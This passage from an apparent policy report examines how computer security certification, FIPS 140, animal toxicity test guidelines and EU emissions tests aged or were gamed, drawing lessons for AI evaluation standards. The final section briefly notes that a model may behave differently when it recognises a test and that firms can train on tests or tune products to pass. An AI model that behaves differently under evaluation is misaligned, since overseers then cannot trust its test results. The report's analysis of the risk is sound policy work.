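For now, testers can reuse their investments fairly easily, because much of the money goes into shared software such as Inspect, which can run both new and old tasks. Reuse would become harder if laboratories had to seek accreditation for each named method. Governments also do not yet have an arrangement for accepting each other's test results on general-purpose models, as they do for toxicity data. The International Network has published common advice, but any member can depart from it without losing access to a market. If members began to accept each other's results,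 developers would spend less on repeated tests, but one country could no longer improve its method without affecting the rest.

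## Computer security certification: the Orange Book, Common Criteria and FIPS 140

Governments have certified the security of computer products since the early 1980s, which provides more than 40 years of evidence on how codified software tests age. Several of the conditions that favour inertia were present: government buyers had to choose from lists of evaluated products, laboratories earned fees from the existing method, and countries later agreed to accept each other's certificates.

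The United States has relied mainly on three schemes to certify computer security. The Orange Book graded whole systems, mostly operating systems, and the Common Criteria, an international framework, replaced it at the end of the 1990s. FIPS 140 has been used alongside both and covers cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that carries out encryption.

### The Orange Book and its classes

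In the late 1960s, the US military began sharing large computers among many users, some of whom lacked clearance for the secret files stored there. After years of paying for research on secure systems, the Department of Defense decided to evaluate commercial products instead. In 1981, it set up the National Computer Security Center (NCSC) within the National Security Agency (NSA). The Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, usually known as the Orange Book, followed in August 1983. Lipner, who reviewed the criteria before publication, tells this history partly from experience in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*.

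In the lower classes of the Orange Book, access controls are discretionary, so the owner of a file decides who may read it. From class B1 upwards, they are also mandatory. If a file is labelled "secret", the system blocks anyone without that clearance from reading it, even if the owner wants to share it, and stops programs from copying its contents into an unclassified file.

The table combines class descriptions from the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) with Lipner's counts of completed evaluations, which include repeat evaluations of the same product.

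| Class | Main requirement | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| D | None; for systems that failed to reach a higher class | Not counted |
| C1 | Users can protect their own files | 1 |
| C2 | Individual logins and records of what each user does | 32 |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory controls | 28 |
| B2 | A formal security model that covers the whole system | 6 |
| B3 | A tamperproof core, small enough to analyse, that checks every access | 5 |
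| A1 | The features of B3, with formal verification of the design | 4 |

The NCSC expected vendors to start at C2, add labels to reach B1, and then build products for B2 and above, where it thought the interesting work was. Its staff called B1 "mandatory access control training wheels". They also assumed that commercial customers would want mandatory controls.

By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems, Multics and SCOMP, had completed an Orange Book evaluation at class B2 or above. Digital Equipment cancelled a high-security product that year because the market was too small. Military users also had trouble with the controls. In a Naval Research Laboratory experiment, a message system based on the controls' underlying mathematical model was almost unusable. Designers could make such systems workable by adding exceptions, but the exceptions undermined the model.

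This was mostly a bad guess from the start, so it isn't a good example of ossification. But the Orange Book's format made its effects worse, because each class bundled security features with a level of checking. Faigin (2013), in *Musings on a Book of Orange*, points out that secret files on a shared computer need a thoroughly checked design, which also has many other uses. A bank that wanted such a design had to take the military labels as well.

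### Disputes over what the text meant

Vendors soon found that evaluators' interpretation of the criteria could vary even though the text was fixed. A 1982 draft had named IBM's RACF, a security add-on for mainframes, as a likely C2 product, but the published version dropped all such examples, leaving evaluators with only the wording. In 1984 RACF received only C1, apparently because it didn't ensure that new files were free of data left over from deleted ones.

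The Orange Book's C2 class required access controls on "named objects" such as files and programs, but evaluators and vendors disagreed about whether the term covered the channels through which programs exchange messages. Their online forum on the criteria received more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000. By the mid-1980s, evaluators also insisted on extensive design documents for C2 and B1 products, though the Orange Book required little documentation at those levels. Vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but didn't guide the developers.

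Evaluators can help an old standard last by interpreting it to cover products that its writers didn't foresee. But vendors found the NCSC's process opaque and one-sided, and couldn't be sure what they had to build.

### "C2 by '92" and the problem of networks

In 1987, a federal committee required agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems by 1992, under the slogan "C2 by '92". Vendors completed 20 evaluations in all classes from 1984 to 1990 and another 56 from 1991 to 1998. The annual number peaked at 17 in 1994, two years after the deadline. Lipner thinks the policy worked more or less by default, because nearly every commercial operating system agencies could find had been through a C2 evaluation.

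Meanwhile, offices were connecting their computers, but the Orange Book contained little about networks. The NCSC responded in 1987 with a separate interpretation known as the Red Book. In 1991 the National Research Council still judged the coverage of networks and data integrity (protection against improper changes) inadequate. It also saw "no incentive or reward" for vendors that went beyond the criteria, and called the Orange Book "only an interim stage". Evaluations under the Orange Book continued until the end of the 1990s.

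A security rating could apply to a very narrow configuration. Microsoft's Windows NT 3.5 met its C2 rating only if users disabled networking and the floppy disk drive, according to a report from The Register relayed in *NT scales C2 security heights* (Webster, 1999). An agency that connected the machine to its office network would therefore no longer have had the configuration that the evaluators approved. Windows NT 4.0 later earned C2 with networking enabled, according to Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999). The criteria could thus eventually accommodate a networked product, but that rating came in December 1999, when the Common Criteria were already replacing the Orange Book.

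### What the Orange Book achieved

Most major vendors sought C2 ratings for their operating systems, and the features C2 required, such as access controls and audit records, are common today. Faigin, a security evaluator, argues that "C2 by '92" was one reason Microsoft built stronger security into Windows NT, the basis of today's Windows. A former participant who replied to him considered the evaluations a failure because they yielded few usable products and often ran years behind the market. But the same person credited the programme with spreading security knowledge to commercial developers and improving products across the industry.

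Lipner thinks the programme's negatives outweigh its positives. He considers it an open question whether vendors would have added the C2 features anyway, and says the programme diverted researchers into mandatory controls and formal models that few customers used. The timing fits Faigin's account, but Unix and mainframe vendors also had commercial reasons to improve security, and nobody has separated the programme's effect from theirs.

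### Common Criteria let vendors choose their claims

The Orange Book programme was open only to US vendors, and other countries set up their own schemes. A vendor that wanted to sell to governments on both sides of the Atlantic had to pay for two evaluations. The Common Criteria, signed in 1999, let one evaluation count in several countries.

The Common Criteria separated security features from levels of assurance, which the Orange Book had bundled together. A vendor writes a "security target", which lists what its product claims to do, and an accredited laboratory checks those claims. The seven evaluation levels, EAL1 to EAL7, describe how thorough the evaluation was, not how secure the product is. Buyers can write a "protection profile", a standard set of requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls, but the Common Criteria don't require vendors to use one.

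This framework fixed much less content than the Orange Book, so a vendor with a new kind of product could write a security target for it without waiting for a new edition. The procedure was much more rigid, and in the first years it required as much design documentation as before.

From July 2002, US policy required national security systems to use evaluated products. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), managed by the NSA, ran the American evaluation scheme. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed federal agencies and spoke to vendors, laboratories and officials for its review of the scheme, *Information Assurance* (2006).

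Of the 18 agencies that had bought evaluated products, ten said that products on the list weren't the latest versions, and seven said that products they needed weren't listed. Vendors took about six months on average to complete the required documents before testing could begin. The number of products in evaluation had grown from about 20 in 2002 to 142 in February 2006, but NIAP had lost about ten of the people who checked the laboratories' work, and training a replacement took one to two years.

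In the same review, 15 of the 18 agencies said that evaluated products had helped them, most often in deciding what to buy. Six of the seven vendors that GAO visited said evaluation had improved how they developed software. NIAP officials said that evaluators found flaws in nearly every product, and that an evaluation led to two or three fixes on average. If that average held for all 127 products evaluated by then, the scheme had prompted roughly 250 to 380 fixes.

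It isn't clear how much those fixes mattered. A vendor could also remove a flawed feature from the scope of the evaluation instead of fixing it, much as Windows NT 3.5 had passed without networking. NIAP had never measured whether the scheme was effective, and confidentiality agreements between laboratories and vendors made it hard to collect data on flaws and fixes. As a result, NIAP couldn't easily tell which requirements uncovered flaws and which only produced documents.

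### Critics and the cost of staying current

Route Fifty's *Under attack* reports complaints from the following period. Alan Paller of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, said of the evaluations, "You are testing the paperwork." He exaggerated, since GAO describes laboratories testing security functions. But 181 of 186 validated products were at EAL4 or below, where critics said nobody checked the software itself for bugs. Wesley Higaki of the security company Symantec said that buyers often had to choose between an obsolete evaluated product and a current unevaluated one.

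Paller also said that some foreign laboratories were "making a fortune" from easier evaluations and had a reason to resist change. Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the larger problem was that vendors chose and paid the evaluators. He said some vendors went to a second laboratory if the first wouldn't give them what they wanted.

NIAP's director, Audrey Dale, agreed that long evaluations were a huge problem but didn't want to evaluate unfinished products. She pointed out that a vendor could have later releases evaluated only for what had changed.

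*A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice*, by Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier, found that only 22% of products with certificates valid at the time were under a maintenance agreement, or about 15% excluding smart cards and chips. Any update that affected the evaluated part of a product invalidated its certificate, so a vendor that discovered a flaw might have to choose between fixing the product and keeping the certificate.

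Kaluvuri and colleagues found that, among database products at one common assurance level, 85% of those without a maintenance agreement had a publicly known vulnerability, compared with 25% of those with one. This doesn't prove that vendors left flaws in place to protect their certificates. They don't claim that the flaws were in the certified configurations, and vendors that pay for maintenance may be more careful in general.

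### The move to shared protection profiles

By 2005, some member countries had begun to question the method. Independent researchers had been finding vulnerabilities in commercial products since the late 1990s, and evaluated products did no better than others under attack. According to Lipner, the members eventually concluded that the detailed examinations requiring so much design documentation had no benefit.

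Evaluations became narrower, with a shared protection profile specifying the security features that a type of product must have and the tests for each one. In 2014, NIAP stated that broad evaluations of operating systems didn't improve security enough to justify their cost, and that it would limit them to tightly specified tests of particular features.

This was a large change from earlier practice. In the sample that Kaluvuri and colleagues studied, only 14% of certified products conformed to any protection profile. Even the conforming products differed considerably in how many security requirements they covered, so a buyer couldn't assume that two certified databases had passed comparable tests.

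The reform should have shortened evaluations, because vendors no longer had to spend months on design documents. But Lipner gives no times from before and after the change, and Faigin was still describing fights over a slow process in 2013. Even if the reform saved no time, it spared evaluators work they had found of little use.

The protection profiles also brought back some of the Orange Book's rigidity, since they name exact tests. But a firewall profile covers only firewalls, so its authors can revise it without reopening the rules for smart cards. The Orange Book's classes were meant for every kind of system, so any change to them was a much larger undertaking.

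### FIPS 140 and its long transition

NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* explains that NIST regards unvalidated cryptography as providing no protection, as if the data were unencrypted. A federal agency that must encrypt its data therefore has to use a module validated under FIPS 140.

The 2001 date below comes from Encryption Consulting, a security firm, and the 2019 date comes from NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*. The date of the first certificates comes from atsec's *The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP) issues the first FIPS 140-3 certificates* (2022), and the other dates are from NIST's programme page.

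| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2001 | FIPS 140-2 replaces FIPS 140-1 |
| March 2019 | The US government approves FIPS 140-3 |
| September 2020 | NIST begins to accept modules for validation under FIPS 140-3 |
| December 2022 | NIST and its Canadian partner issue the first FIPS 140-3 certificates |
| June 2024 | NIST introduces two-year interim validations to reduce the backlog |
| September 2026 | FIPS 140-2 certificates lose their active status |

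Agencies could therefore choose FIPS 140-2 modules for new systems for 25 years after the standard was published, and for seven and a half years after its successor was approved. NIST could still retire old algorithms during that time, because it keeps a separate schedule for doing so and can move modules that rely on them to a "historical" list without rewriting the standard. Since February 2024, for example, vendors have been unable to submit new modules that offer key generation for DSA, an old signature method, as an approved function. Algorithm choices probably age faster than any other part of the standard, so this arrangement prevented much of the harm from the long wait between editions.

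### The validation queue

An accredited laboratory first tests a module, and NIST and its Canadian partner then review the laboratory's report. The *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* (2026), sec-certs' copy of NIST's list, shows 218 modules at the first stage in February 2026. By June, sec-certs recorded 233. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) shows 181 at the second stage on 30 November.

For example, the module in Apricorn's Aegis Secure Key 3.0, an encrypted USB drive, had been on the laboratory list since November 2024. Apricorn (2026) announced the module's validation 22 months later, on 10 September 2026.

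NIST already called the backlog "significant" in September 2020, in an earlier edition of *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2020). More government reviewers would solve only part of the problem, because about 50 of the 172 modules that NIST named in the November list were waiting for a laboratory to respond to comments. Others hadn't reached a reviewer, and modules reach one only after the laboratory has paid a fee.

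### When a patch costs a certificate

A validation covers one exact version of a module. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026), a security blogger's article, calls validation a snapshot. If a vendor fixes a flaw inside the module, the fixed version is not validated until the vendor completes some form of revalidation. Until then, an agency can keep the validated version with the flaw or install the fixed one, which NIST in principle treats as no encryption at all.

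In December 2013, the project behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, announced that it wouldn't fix a bug in its validated module, partly because changing the module would take considerable expense and effort. The bug stopped a random-number generator called Dual EC DRBG from working. Leaving the bug in place did little harm, since nobody could have been using the generator and many cryptographers already suspected that the NSA had built a back door into it. The project also planned to remove the generator. The cost of revalidation discouraged a simple repair, but the case doesn't show that it left users exposed.

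The rules can also introduce flaws. 808bits describes a certified model of the YubiKey, a hardware security key, that was weaker than the consumer version because of the self-tests FIPS requires. The article also reports one unnamed sales engineer's estimate that over 90% of customers who buy a certain kind of FIPS-validated hardware run it with FIPS mode off. If that is even roughly right, many buyers don't use the configuration that was certified.

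The same article still credits FIPS with getting rid of a generation of worthless encryption products and calls "no validation, no purchase" a sensible minimum. That benefit depends on tests that bad products fail, and such tests can stay useful for a long time even if they don't distinguish good products from excellent ones.

### What happened in September 2026

The remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to the historical list on 21 September 2026 (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). NIST had announced the date at least six years earlier. Agencies may keep these modules in existing systems, and NIST supports buying more of them for that purpose, but agencies can no longer choose them for new systems.

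The deadline therefore phased out the old edition, but it couldn't create enough products that met the new one. NIST had warned that buyers might have a limited selection of FIPS 140-3 modules for several years. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, reports that only 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December covered ML-KEM or ML-DSA, two newer algorithms designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

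OpenSSL released both algorithms in April 2025, but its module didn't receive a certificate until November 2026, about 19 months later. Companies that build OpenSSL into their products must then adopt and test the validated version before their customers can use it. Web browsers, which most people use without any FIPS requirement, already had post-quantum encryption. Organisations that had to follow the strictest rules, and presumably had the most to protect, were among the last to get it.

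### Slow certification and outdated criteria

These problems have different causes, though people often describe them all as certification falling behind technology. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would have happened if certification had taken a single day.

| Case | Would one-day certification have solved it? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Few customers for class B2 and above | No | A wrong assumption in the criteria |
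| Windows NT 3.5 rated without networking | Probably not | Criteria designed for isolated computers |
| Old versions on the 2006 list | Mostly | Slow and costly evaluation |
| Certificates lost after a patch | Mostly | Certificates tied to exact versions |
| OpenSSL's 19-month wait | Yes | Slow validation |
| FIPS 140-2 in use until 2026 | Partly | A slow change of edition, then a backlog |

Only the Windows NT case comes close to ossification in the strict sense, and even then Microsoft may have chosen the narrow configuration because it was the quickest to evaluate. Most of the later trouble came from slow certification under criteria that were flexible or reasonably up to date. Revising the standards more often wouldn't have helped much and could have made the delays worse, because laboratories and vendors would have had to learn new rules while the queue grew.

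Slow certification would affect AI developers more than most software vendors. If a developer updated its model every three months and certification took 19 months, as it did for OpenSSL, six newer versions would be out before the first certificate arrived. Even if the test were excellent, the certificate would describe a model that few people used. Evaluating only the changes, as the Common Criteria allow, is also harder for AI, because further training can alter a model's behaviour in areas that the developer didn't mean to change.

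As with the networking exclusion, an AI model might pass a safety test without internet access or tools and then go on sale with both. The Code of Practice should prevent this by requiring the test set-up to match expected use. Windows NT 3.5, evaluated without networking, would not have met that requirement for use in a networked office.

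## Animal toxicity tests in regulatory guidelines

Chemical safety rules kept some named tests after scientists had found serious faults in them. These are clearer examples of ossification than computer security certification, where the problem was mostly slow procedures. The traditional form of the LD50 test, which finds the dose of a substance that kills half the animals in a group, remained an official method until 2002. The Draize test, in which a technician puts a substance into rabbits' eyes and scores the damage, dates from 1944 and is still an official method.

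### The LD50 test

The British pharmacologist J. W. Trevan proposed the LD50 test in 1927 to rank the toxicity of substances meant for human use, according to *A statistical evaluation of the effects of gender differences*. The tester gives groups of animals different doses, counts the deaths and estimates the dose that would kill half the animals, in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. *Analysis of Public Oral Toxicity Data from REACH Registrations 2008–2014* reports that early versions of the test used up to 150 animals per substance.

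In 1981 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that publishes methods for testing chemicals, adopted the test as Test Guideline 401. Accounts differ on how many animals it required. OECD's *Proposal for the Updating of Three Guidelines* (2001) gives 30, and says a 1987 revision cut the number to 20 to improve animal welfare. Acute oral tests still accounted for about a third of the animals used in toxicology in the 1990s. The toxicologist Gerhard Zbinden called the standard test little more than "a ritual mass execution of animals".

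Reporting the result as a single figure also overstated the test's precision. If five out of ten animals die at a given dose, the 95% confidence interval for the true death rate at that dose runs from about 19% to 81%. Regulators rarely needed an exact figure. They mostly use the LD50 to put a chemical into a hazard class, which determines its warning labels and transport rules. The main class boundaries are at 5, 50, 300 and 2,000 mg/kg, so a chemical with an LD50 of 700 mg/kg is in the same class as one with an LD50 of 1,400 mg/kg.

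The OECD adopted three alternatives that use far fewer animals. The numbers below come from the Canadian Council on Animal Care's summary, *Acute Mammalian Oral Toxicity*, and from *Improved up-and-down procedure for acute toxicity measurement with reliable LD50*.

| Guideline | First adopted | Procedure | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 420, fixed dose | 1992 | Give one of four set doses and look for clear signs of poisoning | 5–9 |
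| 423, acute toxic class | 1996 | Give set doses to small groups; deaths decide the next step | 5–9 |
| 425, up-and-down | 1998 | Dose one animal at a time; lower the dose after a death and raise it after a survival | 4–15 |

Suppose a tester uses the up-and-down procedure on a chemical whose true LD50 is 900 mg/kg. The first rat survives 175 mg/kg and the second survives 550, but the third dies at 1,750. The fourth survives 550 and the fifth dies at 1,750. These results already suggest an LD50 between 550 and 1,750, which is within one hazard class. However, the tester normally waits 48 hours between animals, so the test can take 20 to 42 days, compared with 14 days for a traditional one.

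### Why Guideline 401 lasted another ten years

Laboratories could use the fixed-dose procedure from 1992, but the OECD didn't delete Guideline 401 until December 2002, partly because the alternatives didn't yet do everything regulators wanted. The OECD sent its members a questionnaire asking why they needed acute toxicity data, and in June 1999 the members agreed in principle to delete Guideline 401 once experts had thoroughly revised the alternatives. Possible legal complications and problems with testing mixtures then delayed the work. Countries had also agreed on new LD50 boundaries for hazard classes, which, according to OECD's *Acute Oral Toxicity* (2001), differed from those in the 1992 version of the fixed-dose procedure.

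Ossification therefore explains only part of the delay. A better test existed for many purposes in 1992, but until the 2001 revisions regulators could reasonably argue that it wasn't a full replacement. It is easier to blame procedure for the three and a half years between the agreement in principle and the deletion, though experts spent much of that time improving the replacements.

The other reason was an agreement called the Mutual Acceptance of Data. Under a 1981 decision, OECD countries accept each other's safety data if the laboratory followed an OECD test guideline and the OECD's rules on good laboratory practice. A company can test a chemical on rats in Germany and submit the same study in Japan and the United States. This saves money and animals, but it means no country can retire a test alone. As long as Guideline 401 was part of the agreement, a government that disliked it still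 had to accept studies from abroad that used it. A company that tried a newer method before the OECD adopted it risked having to repeat the study.

The agreement also made the deletion effective once members had approved it. Studies begun under Guideline 401 after 17 December 2002 had no guarantee of acceptance, and the OECD warned that companies might have to repeat them with one of the alternatives. Laboratories had a year to learn the new procedures. Studies begun before the deadline stayed valid, even if a company submitted them years later, so companies did not have to repeat them on more animals.

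### The Draize test and its variability

In a Draize test, a technician puts a tenth of a millilitre of a test substance into a rabbit's eye and checks the eye for up to 21 days. They score the cloudiness of the cornea from 0 to 4, damage to the iris from 0 to 2, redness from 0 to 3 and swelling from 0 to 4. The scores place the substance in Category 1 (serious or lasting damage), Category 2 (irritation that heals) or no category.

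These scores depend on the observer's judgement. Weil and Scala (1971), in *Study of intra- and interlaboratory variability*, compared results from up to 24 laboratories. Some laboratories rated certain materials the most irritating of the set, while others rated the same materials the least irritating. Weil and Scala thought the main cause was differences in how people scored the eyes. In a later study of seven materials, most of the ten laboratories could at least tell irritants from non-irritants.

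Much larger datasets show a similar pattern. Luechtefeld, Maertens and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of Draize Eye Irritation Testing and its Prediction*, collected 9,782 Draize records on 3,420 substances from European safety dossiers. About a fifth of the records held results inferred from similar substances rather than measured in a test. For 491 substances with repeated results that the researchers could classify, a finding of "non-irritant" recurred 94% of the time and a finding of serious damage about 74%. After a finding of serious damage, another test had a 10% chance of finding no irritation. Mild irritation was the least dependable finding. Of 86 substances with at least one such result, 77 also had a result of "non-irritant".

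Even without differences between laboratories, the category depends on which rabbits the tester uses. Adriaens, Barroso and colleagues (2013), in *Retrospective analysis of the Draize test for serious eye damage/eye irritation*, simulated 10,000 chemicals at a time by drawing three rabbits at random from past studies of chemicals in the same category. At least 11% of Category 1 chemicals could have come out as Category 2, and in one database about 12% of Category 2 chemicals could have come out with no category. Harmless chemicals almost never came out in a higher category. The simulation can't show which result is right when two disagree.

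### How a new method is validated

To win acceptance, a non-animal method usually has to give consistent results in several laboratories and predict the hazard well enough. A European project on skin irritation shows what this involves:

1. Five methods entered a preliminary study. Two failed because their results weren't reproducible enough.
2. The other three were reproducible but predicted the effects of 20 test chemicals poorly, so scientists refined them.
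3. In 2001, the organisers discussed how to run a formal validation study. Two methods that use reconstructed human skin later reached its main phase, in which three laboratories tested each one on 58 chemicals.
4. Independent reviewers assessed the results, and OECD members approved a guideline in 2010.

It therefore took about nine years to get from planning the formal study to an international guideline, not counting the preliminary work.

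New eye tests gained acceptance for some hazard categories before others. *Interlaboratory assessment of the bovine corneal opacity and permeability (BCOP) assay* describes a 12-laboratory study, with 52 substances, of a method that measures damage to cow corneas from slaughterhouses. By the end of 2013, the OECD had accepted this test and two others for identifying chemicals that cause serious eye damage, and two of the three for identifying chemicals that need no warning. None could reliably identify the irritants in between. In 2022, the OECD adopted Guideline 467, which combines several non-animal results to assign certain liquids to any of the three groups.

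### Judging a new test against an unreliable one

Validation studies usually treat the animal result as the right answer, partly because there is little standardised human data. This can make a good method look bad. Suppose 100 chemicals irritate human eyes and 100 don't. Rabbits miss 12 of the irritants and make no other mistakes, so they clear 112 chemicals. A new method that is right every time clears only 100 of those 112. The study would report that it correctly identifies

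100 / 112 ≈ 89%

of harmless chemicals, and a regulator that required 95% would reject a perfect test. A method that reproduced every mistake the rabbits made would score 100%.

Something similar may have happened in the skin project, where both human-skin models made false predictions around the rabbit score that separates irritants from non-irritants. Rabbit test results are also unreliable around that score. *Analysis of variability in the rabbit skin irritation assay* found that mild and moderate results each had less than a 50% chance of recurring in another test.

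Adriaens and colleagues suggest lowering the required scores to allow for the animal test's own variability, and choosing reference chemicals that gave consistent results across rabbits. Both changes make the comparison fairer, but a study that leaves out difficult chemicals can't show how a method handles them. A regulator could also check whether the new method agrees with the animal test about as well as repeated animal tests agree with each other. *Predicting toxicity of chemicals* reports that, for a range of OECD animal tests, a toxic finding recurred only 69% of the time on average. A standards body would have the same problem if it accepted a new AI evaluation only when its scores matched the old one's.

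Rise for Animals objects in *FDA Wants to Drop “Animal” from Its Rules. Let’s Lock It In* (2026) that animal tests never had to be validated themselves. The objection is fair for the Draize test, which, judging by Weil and Scala's results, might well have failed the reproducibility check that eliminated two of the skin methods.

### What the replacements missed

Defenders of animal tests can reasonably argue that some damage takes time to show. Adriaens and colleagues found that 36–65% of Category 1 chemicals, depending on the database, were in that category only because the damage persisted. These chemicals often had low early scores. An isolated cow cornea shows immediate injury but not whether a living eye would heal, so a regulator who relied on it alone would have missed some chemicals that cause lasting harm. In 2013, two methods that followed healing in isolated corneas for several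 days still hadn't been formally validated.

Some of this apparent advantage came from the scoring rules. Of 191 Category 1 chemicals, 12 qualified only because of very slight redness or swelling on day 21, and some redness can occur even in untreated eyes. Removing those 12 would still leave most of the chemicals with persistent effects.

The argument is stronger for harm that involves the whole body, such as damage to a foetus or to organs after months of exposure. US regulators began to require animal safety studies for new drugs after thalidomide, taken during pregnancy, caused limb defects in children. The US Food and Drug Administration's progress report *Reducing Animal Testing in Nonclinical Studies* (2026) says that validated alternatives exist for skin sensitisation but not for developmental or chronic toxicity.

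Tests on whole animals can also miss severe reactions. In 2006, six volunteers became critically ill after receiving TGN1412, an antibody that monkeys had tolerated at up to 500 times the dose. The drug's target works differently in humans. The FDA says that tests on human blood and immune cells can now predict such reactions, although the title of a paper it cites calls whole-blood versions "poorly predictive" for TGN1412.

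The same report points out that over 90% of drugs that appear safe in animals never win approval. That figure is weak evidence against animal safety tests, since it includes drugs that were safe but didn't work. It also leaves out the dangerous drugs that animal tests stopped before anyone took them.

### The FDA's changes from 2022 to 2026

In December 2022, Congress replaced the requirement for animal tests before human drug trials with a requirement for "nonclinical tests", which can include cell cultures and computer models as well as animals. But the law, the FDA Modernization Act 2.0, didn't order the FDA to rewrite its own regulations, which companies and reviewers use day to day. The regulations continued to refer to animal studies, and Roll Call's *RFK Jr.’s moves on animal testing spur Capitol Hill action* (2026) reports that the agency delayed implementing the law.

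The FDA moved faster after April 2025, when it published its *Roadmap to Reducing Animal Testing in Preclinical Safety Studies*. It planned to start with monoclonal antibodies, a large class of drugs that companies often test on monkeys, and eventually to make animal studies the exception.

| Change | Date | Form or status |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter monkey studies for many antibodies | December 2025 | Draft guidance |
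| General principles for validating new methods | March 2026 | Draft guidance |
| More freedom to replace horseshoe crab blood in tests for bacterial toxins | March 2026 | Updated guidance |
| "Nonclinical" instead of "animal" in the regulations | September 2026 | In effect in February 2027 at the earliest |
| FDA Modernization Act 3.0, which would require the new regulations | July 2026 | Passed by the House and Senate in different versions |

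The draft guidance on antibodies is the most concrete change. Companies used to dose monkeys for six months, but the draft allows three months if other evidence about the risks supports it, and in some cases no monkey study at all. A typical programme uses 144 monkeys, which now cost up to $50,000 each. The total of up to $7.2 million is roughly 1% of the cost of developing an antibody, so the time saved may matter more to companies than the price of the animals.

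The validation principles cover whether a method has a defined purpose, reflects human biology, works reliably and suits the decision at hand. As the FDA summarises them, they don't require agreement with an animal test. A developer could therefore avoid the problem that held back replacements for the Draize test, as long as reviewers accept other evidence of accuracy.

It's harder to tell how much practice has changed. The FDA expects to save hundreds of primates a year, but in April 2026 it was still planning the systems to track animal use. It also counts its approval of an AI tool for drug development as progress, although the tool helps score liver biopsies in human trials and doesn't replace an animal test. The FDA (2026) says the September rule doesn't change the standard of evidence, and the agency could still withdraw the rule if it receives significant objections by 7 December.

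Foreign regulators limit the effect too. A company that sells a drug worldwide has to satisfy the most conservative regulator among its markets, so it may run the monkey study even if the FDA no longer wants it. In August 2026, some drug companies and laboratory-animal groups also asked the FDA for flexibility to choose when to test cancer drugs on animals, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders call for flexibility in guidance aimed at reducing animal testing*.

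### What retired a test

The OECD ended Guideline 401 by deleting it on a fixed date, with a year's notice and replacements ready. The deletion covered only the oral test, and the equivalent test for inhaled substances kept a similar design for years afterwards. Two of the three replacements for the oral test still use death as the endpoint, and *New supporting data to guide the use of evident toxicity* (2023) suggests that laboratories may avoid the third because the signs of poisoning it relies on seem too subjective.

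The European Union banned animal testing of new cosmetic ingredients and required companies to assess safety by other means, even though some kinds of harm still had no validated alternative. This ended the Draize test for cosmetics in Europe, but in early 2016 European rules still recommended it for industrial chemicals that a company made or imported in quantities above ten tonnes a year.

Demand for a test can also fall without a ban. In the dossiers that Luechtefeld and colleagues studied, the number of Draize tests peaked around 1985 and then declined for a decade, before the OECD had accepted any of the replacements. The researchers don't establish why, and companies may have had fewer new chemicals to test. The test stayed in the guidelines, so companies could still use it.

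The 2022 US law allowed companies to use other methods but set no end date for any animal test. Nearly four years later, the FDA still accepted animal studies.

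## Which AI evaluations lose their meaning fastest as compliance targets

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that public benchmarks lose their meaning fastest when firms have a reason to score well. AI developers can prepare for a test, and a model may behave differently if it recognises one. Animal toxicity tests had many faults, but a chemical could not change its behaviour because it was being tested. Trials with human participants and rules about process probably keep their meaning longer than public benchmarks. Much of this comparison is inferred, because few rules yet attach a legal benefit to a particular score.

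### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, said that a statistical pattern is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording the idea in 1996 and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it a year later. Most people now know Goodhart's law in her version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

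Some measures lose less of their meaning than others when they become targets. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further stops helping the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure is very wrong. Suppose a buyer picks the highest-scoring of many models. The winner is probably a good model if no score exceeds true ability by much, but if a few scores are far too high, the winner is probably one of those models.

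A firm under pressure to pass a test can inflate its result by testing many versions of a model and reporting the best score. If ten equally good versions each have a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score will be about 3 points too high on average. With 27 versions, it will be about 4 points too high. *Embedded Agency* treats this kind of error as the easiest to correct, and a tester who knows how many versions the firm tried can adjust for it.

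A firm can also train the model on the test, which raises its score more than its ability. It can build a product that behaves well only under test conditions. Or it can neglect whatever the test leaves out, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured work.

### Vehicle emissions under two European tests

Vehicle emissions show the size of the distortion unusually well because researchers can compare a car's laboratory result with the fuel it burns on the road. EU carmakers used to measure carbon dioxide emissions on a rolling road using the New European Driving Cycle, a procedure last amended in the 1990s. In 2009 the EU set mandatory limits on each manufacturer's average official emissions, with penalties for exceeding them.

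*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) covers about 1.3 million cars from eight countries. Real emissions from new cars exceeded official figures by about 8% in 2001 and 39% in 2017. Over that period, the official average fell by 30%, but the estimated real average fell by 10%.

The yearly estimates imply that the gap grew by about 1.2 percentage points a year from 2001 to 2008 and about 3 points a year from 2008 to 2015. The faster growth fits the arrival of mandatory limits. But the gap was already growing before, possibly because many governments taxed cars according to their official emissions.

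Much of the gap came from small choices within the procedure. By one estimate that Tietge and colleagues cite, more than half of it came from tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory test. By another, more than a third came from manufacturers' figures for air and rolling resistance, which were lower than those measured by independent organisations. The rule put more honest carmakers at a disadvantage, because reporting realistic figures meant spending more to meet the same target.

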